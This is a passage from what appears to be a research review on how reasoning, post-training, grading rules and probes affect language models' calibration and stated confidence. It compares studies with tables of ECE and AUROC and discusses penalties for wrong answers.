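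| | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Calibration error (ECE) fell in all six comparisons because the models stated less confidence, even though accuracy fell in four of them. If nearly all the error on NonambigQA was overconfidence, average confidence fell from about 81% for Qwen2.5 to about 69% for the reasoning model built on it. AUROC also rose, though only by 0.01 to 0.03 in the Qwen and EXAONE pairs. On competition mathematics, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues had found lower calibration error mainly because reasoning models solved more problems.

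The reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration in 33 of 36 comparisons across all the question sets. That count may not be reliable, because the published figures for Qwen3's reasoning mode match those of another model, QwQ, exactly on every set. One model's results were probably copied into the other's row, so the table leaves out both.

In the three exceptions, the chat model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice reasoning questions. Yoon and colleagues found that chat models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the nearest option and stated 85%. Yoon and colleagues regard this as an unfair advantage, but it also shows how working out an answer lets a model check for errors. A model that calculates 398 can detect a mistake if the only options are 388, 408 and 418.

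To find out which part of the reasoning improved calibration, researchers removed one component at a time from the chains of reasoning written by R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model answer again from what was left. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the chains in two of the conditions.

| What the model reasoned from | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
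| Its full chain | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No explicit assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No phrases such as "I think" or "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain at all | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most. With only the steps that supported its answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning. In the Cleisthenes example, this would mean deleting Pericles and keeping the Council of 500. Removing the explicit confidence assessment made little difference, so the improvement came mostly from thinking about the question.

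Removing the hedging phrases raised ECE but also raised AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model then stated a confidence of either 95% or 65% almost every time. Its answers at 95% were usually right and those at 65% usually wrong, so the stated confidence ranked the answers well even though it was too high.

GPT-4.1's edits also made the chains shorter and less like the model's own writing, which could have affected the results. But two further experiments support the same conclusion. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at ten-percent intervals, reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while chat models showed no consistent improvement and sometimes got worse. Chat models' calibration did improve when the prompt included three examples of a reasoning model considering alternatives, so the benefit doesn't require special training. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell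 from 0.338 to 0.126, while its accuracy rose by less than three points.

### When more reasoning raises confidence

Considering alternatives may help, but Yoon and colleagues found no consistent further improvement from longer reasoning. They tested this by adding the word "Wait" at the end of a chain of reasoning so that the model would continue.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average across five question sets. On the graduate science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more.

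They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. More reasoning raised it by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude, which means the models became surer of wrong answers. This alone doesn't show that their judgement got worse, because confidence in right answers may have risen just as much.

A question about two American artists illustrates how this could happen. A model was asked when Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It reasoned that both men were active in the early 1960s, settled on 1961 and stated 75% confidence. The right answer is 1969. The model's steps made 1961 sound reasonable without providing any evidence about the commission.

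Mei and colleagues then gave the reasoning to a model in a new session and asked it to look for flaws. The model found that the date relied on biographical guesses and lowered the confidence to 20%. A chain of reasoning can therefore help with a recall question even if it contains no real check, because it can reveal that the model was guessing. On average, asking for flaws reduced ECE on SimpleQA, while a neutral request to think about the reasoning increased it. But a prompt that asks for flaws may just lower confidence in everything, which improves calibration most where accuracy is low. The strictest version of the prompt slightly raised ECE on an easier set, and Claude's overall calibration got worse.

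*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes a model's text more consistent with itself, and that this consistency raises the confidence the model reports. If so, confidence could rise without any new evidence.

The clearest evidence for this comes from Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*. They gave seven chat models more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects from the MMLU test. Each model answered each question once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning, and the researchers recorded the token probability of the letter it chose. Reasoning raised this probability for every model, and by more on wrong answers than on right ones. The difference may arise partly because the probabilities of right answers were already close to 100% and had less room to rise.

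When a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning, its accuracy was the same, so only a change in confidence could affect its calibration. On these questions, ECE rose with reasoning for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. In one example, a model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, the model wrongly described the correct answer, a slow heartbeat, as a symptom, but it chose that option anyway and gave it a probability about ten points higher than when it answered directly.

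These results don't show that the models would have stated higher confidence, because token probabilities measured after a chain of reasoning can be high even when the reasoning is poor.

### Looking up the evidence

If a model lacks a fact, a search might help more than further reasoning. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested both in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They asked models to predict the confidence label (low, medium, high or very high) that scientists had given to statements in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

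Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash restored 41.7% of the labels correctly. A little reasoning raised this to 45.0%, but accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model also overestimated the scientists' confidence, by 6% without reasoning and by 21.3% at 384 tokens. On a similar task using official ratings of whether substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

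This overconfidence differs from the kind in the other studies because the model was estimating how sure scientists were, not how likely its own answer was to be right. It could be almost certain that scientists had low confidence in a statement, or choose "very high" as a wild guess.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information limits models more than reasoning does. However, the climate reports are online and print each label next to its statement, so the model may have found the labels. That would still show what recall questions need, but we could learn little from it about whether search helps a model weigh evidence.

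In a small trial, search made models' estimates worse overall when nobody had published the answers. Hobor and colleagues asked the models for population statistics that the researchers had calculated themselves from survey data and other records. With search, the typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they changed different things and measured confidence in different ways.

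| Study | Models | Questions | What changed | What counted as confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Open models, 32 billion parameters | TriviaQA, web searches | Reasoning model instead of chat model | Stated confidence, in ten bands | Better calibration |
| Mei and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | SimpleQA | More reasoning effort | Stated percentage | Worse calibration |
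| Fu and colleagues | Seven chat models | MMLU | Reasoning before answering | Token probability of a letter | Worse ECE for five of seven |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Climate and cancer ratings | Larger reasoning budget | Estimate of scientists' confidence | Larger overestimates |
| Hobor and colleagues | Nine reasoning models | Population statistics | More reasoning effort | Range meant to be 95% certain | No consistent change |

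Much of the conflict comes from a difference in what the studies compared. Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in models that already reasoned. Some reasoning could improve calibration even if further reasoning does not, as the experiment with "Wait" suggests. The poor results for chat models on MMLU also fit those on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, where ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help chat models. Such reasoning may contain few alternatives and consist mostly of text that supports the answer.

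One conflict is harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues found that training a Qwen model of the same size on DeepSeek-R1's solutions raised its ECE on SimpleQA. But Yoon and colleagues found that the same kind of training cut ECE on TriviaQA by about two-thirds. Yoon and colleagues had prompted the model to assess its confidence explicitly, but removing that step changed little, so the difference in prompts is probably not the main reason.

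The questions may matter more. Many TriviaQA questions are about well-known subjects, so a model can compare rival answers using other facts it has learned. SimpleQA questions are about details such as the date of the Serra commission, where related facts make several answers plausible but don't show which is right. If this explanation is right, the important distinction is whether the model has learned anything that counts against a wrong answer, and for some recall questions it would have. Nobody has yet checked this by giving one model both sets of questions with the same prompt and interrupting its reasoning at several points.

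Longer reasoning has a clearer benefit on some tasks. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) studied problems with more than one correct solution, where a model may stop too early and assume it has found them all. Longer chains of reasoning reduced overconfidence. As the problems became more complex, models with long chains lowered their confidence, while those with short chains stayed confident and missed more solutions.

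### Models and people after a quiz

People can also learn from an attempt, but they don't always. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, had people and chatbots predict their scores before two games and estimate them afterwards. In one game, they tried to identify 20 quick sketches. In the other, a trivia game, they judged whether each of 22 numbers, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024, was higher or lower than a given value. Nobody received feedback during the scored rounds.

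| Game | Player | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

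On the sketches, people estimated their scores more accurately after playing than before, while both chatbots became less accurate. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch on average but afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

On the trivia questions, by contrast, both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their actual scores, while people became underconfident and their average error did not change significantly. The sketch results, but not the trivia results, support Bittel's statement in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (a Carnegie Mellon University article about the research) that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations.

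The players also rated each answer separately. On the sketches, these ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for people and 0.76 for ChatGPT. On trivia, people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the chatbots' ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. Both people and models judged their answers better when they could check them against the question itself. A player can see whether a guess of "owl" fits the drawing, but has little evidence for checking a guess about home runs. The models are old, however, and guessing between "higher" and "lower" makes it especially hard to tell knowledge from luck.

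ChatGPT could rank its sketch guesses well and still overestimate its total score by more than three. So an attempt can give a model useful information about which answers are right without correcting its overall confidence.

### Wrong answers that return every time

Asking a question again exposes an error only if the answers vary. A model that is guessing where the Austrian footballer was born will name many different towns. But if a model has learned a false association and gives Graz a 95% probability, it will answer Graz about 19 times out of 20, which makes the error look like knowledge.

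Models can also repeat errors on reasoning questions. A model that forgets to carry a digit probably won't make that mistake on another attempt, but one that misremembers a formula for the pH of an acid will probably use it again and get the same wrong result. Recall may be more prone to repeated errors, because the same association can supply the whole answer each time.

Some of these stable errors occur even when the model has learned the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found highly certain false answers of this kind across models and datasets. *HACK* (2025) found that between 9% and 43% of the false answers models gave despite having the relevant knowledge were highly certain, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Right answers were still more certain on average, so certainty remained informative. But many right answers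 had low certainty, and no threshold would have cleanly separated them from the false ones.

Making the output more random does not reliably reduce overconfidence. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* reports that, on the problems with several solutions, added randomness had little effect on ECE and did not lead models to explore other approaches.

Changing the question may help more. When a model has the right fact but a particular wording brings out a wrong one, another wording may produce the right answer, as Kim and colleagues found with their paraphrases. A researcher can also ask about the fact in reverse. A model that has attached Geoffrey Hinton's Rosenblatt award to the wrong year might name him every time someone asks who won in 2010, but answer 2014 when asked when he won. The contradiction would expose the error. This is the closest recall equivalent of multiplying 17 by 24 in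 a second way, but it works only if the model has also learned the correct year.

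## How post-training changes what a model says about its certainty

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time could still express low confidence in it. Whether it does depends partly on post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train the model on example conversations, adjust it towards answers that people prefer, and reward it for correct answers to questions that a program can check. This training can change the certainty a model expresses without changing its knowledge.

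Before post-training, a model's token probabilities tend to be close to its accuracy. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It tested the post-trained versions both with the plain prompt used for the base models and in the chat format, which separates the user's messages from the model's. The table averages the results over the six models.

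| Average of six models | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE of the letters' token probabilities | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| ECE of P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| ECE of stated percentages | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |

Post-training raised accuracy by almost four points but tripled the calibration error of the letters' probabilities. The chat format added much less.

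These errors cover all four options of each question, not just the one the model chose. The four probabilities add up to about 100% and one option is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25% for any model. The higher error therefore suggests that the probabilities became too extreme, with too much on the favoured option and too little on the others.

For the other two measures, the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, so a model's confidence in them could add up to far more than 100%. If nearly all of the 0.608 was overconfidence, the chat models' stated confidence averaged about 86% across the options, three-quarters of which were wrong. Similarly, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that Qwen3-8B accepted several conflicting answers to the same trivia question.

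Base models' stated percentages also matched their accuracy poorly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.393, and post-training made the match worse. Because MMLU mixes factual questions with calculations, these results can't show whether post-training harms calibration more on recall or on reasoning.

### New facts and confident wording

Post-training could do particular harm on recall questions when its examples contain facts the model lacks. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer "Graz" when asked where an Austrian footballer was born. This trains the model to use a fact it has already learned, or, if it hasn't learned the fact, to name a town without any basis. A worked arithmetic example is less of a problem because the model can learn a method from it.

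In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than examples that matched what it already knew, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Kalai and colleagues, summarising the result, describe false statements as falling early in training and then rising. The experiment measured wrong answers rather than stated certainty, so it supports the idea that models can learn to answer without knowing, but not the idea that they learn to claim 90% certainty.

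Human preferences could raise stated confidence more directly. In a common method, raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then adjust the chat model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined preference data of this kind and found that raters were biased against answers expressing uncertainty.

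Leng and colleagues (2025) looked for the same bias in reward models by attaching high and low confidence figures to identical answers. According to the summary by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, reward models often favoured high confidence whether or not the answer was right, and this trained chat models to be overconfident. If "Geoffrey Hinton, 95% confident" gets a higher reward than "Geoffrey Hinton, 40% confident", a model can increase its reward by stating 95% every time, without learning anything about who won the award.

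Preference training may also affect token probabilities. Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which a model trained towards preferred answers starts to ignore the alternatives. The model then puts most of its probability on one answer, which is consistent with the more extreme probabilities on MMLU.

A preference for confident wording would not by itself make overconfidence worse on recall than on reasoning, because it would raise the stated confidence for a sum as much as for a birthplace. But if a model learns to state about 90% confidence on every question, it will look most overconfident on the kinds of questions it most often gets wrong.

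### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a name correctly, guessing therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. Kalai and colleagues show that under such grading, declining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is.

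"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests. Nine of them, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains false statements.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 600 of 1,000 questions. The cautious one declines the remaining 400 and scores 600. The other guesses on all 400 and gets 10% right, so it scores 640 but also gives 360 wrong answers. A developer who compared only the scores would prefer the model that guesses.

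Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and saying so in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, because a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. Since declining scores zero, answering pays only above the threshold.

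| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 10% chance of being right | At 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.80 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.60 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The paper gives the penalty for a wrong answer at a 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example would still score 600, while the one that guesses would score −440.

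India's engineering entrance exam uses similar penalties, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Many earlier tests of hallucination also penalised errors, but most did not tell the model about the penalty. If the threshold is hidden, a developer has to decide how cautious to make the model, and no imperfect model will do best at every threshold. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can adapt to any threshold. Researchers can also check whether the model answers or declines appropriately at each threshold, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

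The grading argument explains why a model might guess, but not why it would state 90% confidence in the guess. Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer scores zero whether the model says it is 10% or 90% sure. The proposed penalties don't depend on the stated percentage either. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "Sometime in autumn", but a model can give an exact date and still state low confidence in it.

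To influence the percentage, a reward has to include it. If a model's chance of being right is *p* and it states confidence *c*, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) subtracted this squared error from the usual reward for a right answer. They report better calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. This method still doesn't discourage guessing. A model that has a 10% chance of being right, and says so, expects a reward of 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, which is slightly better than zero for declining.

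Reasoning and recall tests both use right-or-wrong grading, but its effects on them may differ. A model can raise its mathematics score by learning to solve more problems, but on facts it has never learned, it can gain points only by guessing. Training for higher scores might therefore reduce abstention more on recall questions than on reasoning questions. The 2025 paper did not train models under different grading rules to test this.

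### Fewer abstentions after reasoning training

Zeng and colleagues counted the questions each model left unattempted on SimpleQA and FreshQA combined, and found that models trained for reasoning abstained far less often.

| Model family | Chat model | Model trained on long solutions | Model with reinforcement learning for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
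| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

In the Qwen models, training on solutions written by a stronger reasoning model was enough to produce the fall, and further reinforcement learning made little difference. Rewards for right answers were therefore not the immediate cause, although they may have shaped the model that wrote the solutions. Another possible cause is that worked solutions seldom end in "I don't know".

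The Qwen reasoning models started from base models, so they might never have learned to decline questions. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested two reasoning models built from chat models. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted and R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78, compared with 2,492 and 1,107 for chat models of the same sizes. Reasoning training seems to have removed an existing tendency to decline.

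The prompt asked every model for its "best guess", so a model that always answered was following instructions. The chat models received the same prompt but declined much more often, so the prompt alone can't explain the difference. But reasoning models may follow this instruction more literally, in which case the counts are weaker evidence of whether they can recognise the limits of their knowledge.

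The extra answers were almost all wrong. On questions that the 32-billion-parameter chat model declined, the reasoning models of the same size got 3.7% and 3.2% right. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests they stated about 75% and 69% confidence. At 3.7% accuracy, answering roughly 2,400 more questions adds about 90 right answers and 2,300 wrong ones, which would raise the score under right-or-wrong grading and greatly reduce it under any of the penalties in the table. DeepSeek-R1 did better, with 11.4% right and an estimated confidence of about 49%.

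Abstention also complicates comparisons of calibration, because Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions a model attempted. A chat model that declines the hardest questions is therefore scored on easier questions than a reasoning model that answers everything. On questions that both kinds of model attempted, the 14-billion-parameter chat model had an ECE of 0.598 and the reasoning models had 0.692 and 0.684, so the reasoning models were clearly worse calibrated even on the same questions. Among the larger models, the chat model had an ECE of 0.591 and the reasoning models had 0.640 and 0.600. The one with 0.600 was trained with reinforcement learning and was about as well calibrated as the chat model.

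Evidence on whether reasoning training reduces abstention is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated. Models also fail to abstain on questions that don't test recall. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that they should not answer directly, such as those with missing information, false premises or unknown answers. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions to the model) helped but did not solve the problem.

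Some recall tests now penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a right answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The test also reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. Neither figure measures calibration. If a model answers 50 questions correctly and 40 wrongly and declines 10, it scores 10 and its error share is 80%. It would get the same figures whether it stated 56% confidence in its 90 answers, which would match its accuracy, or 95%, which would be heavily overconfident.

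### More confidence in the model's own answers

The chat format may raise a model's confidence in an answer by labelling it as the model's own. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers to MMLU questions either as the model's response or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how likely each answer was to be right.

On average, confidence was 16 points higher for the model's "own" answers when measured by P(True), 18 points higher when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when it chose from phrases such as "low" and "very high". The effect varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

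The researchers labelled all four options as the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, so the model had not necessarily chosen them. The label alone was therefore enough to raise confidence. One possible reason is that the model's turns in post-training examples mostly contain good answers, so a model could learn to treat text in that position as reliable.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This reduced ECE by an average of 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. But three-quarters of the options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would tend to reduce ECE. The improvement doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

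The effect could also have raised post-answer confidence in other studies. For example, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* told models in its prompt that they had already answered the problem. Every model received this prompt for both recall and reasoning questions, so the effect would bias the comparison between the two question types only if it were stronger for one of them.

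### What probes find in a model's activations

A model's activations can contain information about its chances of being right that its stated percentage leaves out. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tested this on five open models with simple classifiers called probes. The method was as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it states its confidence, at every eighth layer.
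2. Train a separate probe at each of these layers on answers already marked right or wrong.
3. Choose the layer with the lowest ECE on a small set of answers kept aside for this purpose.
4. Test that probe on new answers and compare it with the model's stated confidence.

The table shows how much the probes changed each measure. Lower ECE and higher AUROC are better.

| Questions | ECE, before answering | ECE, after answering | AUROC, before answering | AUROC, after answering |
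|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Logic | −0.20 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.15 |

Probes improved on stated confidence much more for recall than for mathematics, but for logic they helped about as much as for recall, or more. So the results don't show a gap between internal and stated confidence that is specific to recall. The sampling rule, which limited correct answers to 65% of each dataset, may also have affected the size of the changes.

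The probes had an important advantage because they learned from about 1,000 marked answers, while the models stated their percentages without this feedback. If a model states 90% on every question and gets 60% right, anyone who has marked 1,000 of its answers could replace each 90% with 60%. This would cut ECE from 0.30 to almost zero without using the activations. Some of the 0.17 improvement on recall could come from the same kind of correction.

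AUROC is better evidence because an overall correction doesn't change the order of the confidence figures. The gain of 0.10 on recall suggests that the activations contain information about individual answers that is missing from the models' stated confidence. But a probe might also learn from the marked answers that certain kinds of question are hard, such as those about obscure people. It would then be recognising the type of question from the activations rather than reading the model's own estimate.

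A test across subjects gives this concern some support. The study also trained predictors to match the confidence of the post-answer probes, using activations from before the attempt. These predictors worked on new datasets within the same subject, but gave inconsistent results when applied to a different one, such as from recall to mathematics. They were apparently not based on a single signal of confidence that works for every kind of question. A fairer test of the probes would use the same marked answers to rescale the stated percentages before comparing them with the probes.

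Experiments that alter the activations can show whether a model uses such signals. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) found that changing activations related to uncertainty in Llama-3.1-8B changed the model's stated confidence but mostly not its accuracy. In *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, strengthening or weakening similar signals changed how often the model delegated a question. Removing them had weaker effects, so the model probably doesn't depend on those signals alone.

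The Llama-3.1-8B study compared the model's stated confidence with its own uncertainty between answer options, not with its accuracy. Stated confidence reflected this uncertainty better than chance even before post-training, and post-training strengthened the relation. This result and the finding that post-training harms calibration can both be true. A model that gives an option a probability of 95% and states 95% confidence reports its uncertainty faithfully, but it is overconfident by 25 points if such answers are right only 70% of the time.

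### Training models to state better confidence

Post-training can also improve stated confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in four steps:

1. Ask the model each question ten times and find its most common answer.
2. Calculate how often it gave that answer, for example eight times out of ten.
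3. Look up the model's accuracy on all questions with the same level of agreement. On one set of academic questions, agreement of eight out of ten might correspond to only 35% accuracy.
4. Train the model to give its most common answer with that accuracy as its confidence, after adding a random amount of up to five points either way.

They did this separately with TriviaQA, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and with all three together. The TriviaQA and GSM8K results show whether the gains carried over between trivia and arithmetic.

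| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-4.1-mini: ECE | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B: ECE | Llama 3.1 70B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.62 → 0.83 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.73 → 0.74 |

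Training on one subject reduced ECE on the other in all four cases, but it mostly didn't help the models give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. AUROC rose clearly only when GPT-4.1-mini took the arithmetic test after training on trivia, and that rise is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy on the test also fell from 21% to 6%. The models may have learned to state lower confidence in general, which would reduce ECE on any subject where they were overconfident.

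Arithmetic was also an unusual test of reasoning in this study, because the models had to reply with a whole number and a confidence figure and couldn't write out their working. GPT-4.1-mini got only 46% of the full GSM8K set right this way, while o3-mini got 96% in the tests by Han and colleagues. Steyvers and colleagues then removed many of the questions on which the ten answers agreed, which lowered accuracy further. The ECE of 0.75 before training is therefore weak evidence about overconfidence in worked solutions, and the transfer results may not apply to them either.

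Training on all three sets together reduced ECE to between 0.04 and 0.08 on each of them, for both models. It also helped on two new subjects. For GPT-4.1-mini, ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama. Both models answered about 80% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, a much higher share than on most of the training questions. Training on hard questions may have made them underconfident on easier ones, although ECE alone can't confirm this.

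Learning one way of expressing confidence doesn't always improve another. Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to pick which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This did not reliably improve their stated percentages, and training on percentages did not reliably help them choose between questions. When the models were trained on both tasks together, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on both medical and legal questions fell further, to 0.15. In contrast to the single-task results, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that training Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether to answer or delegate did carry over to its stated confidence.

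Training on agreement between answers does not teach a model which of its consistent answers are false memories. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, the method assigns the same target confidence, apart from the random adjustment, whether that answer is right or wrong. When 90% of such answers are right, the training can make the model's average confidence in them match that accuracy, but a model that names Geoffrey Hinton every time for the 2010 award also learns to state about 90% confidence in that error.
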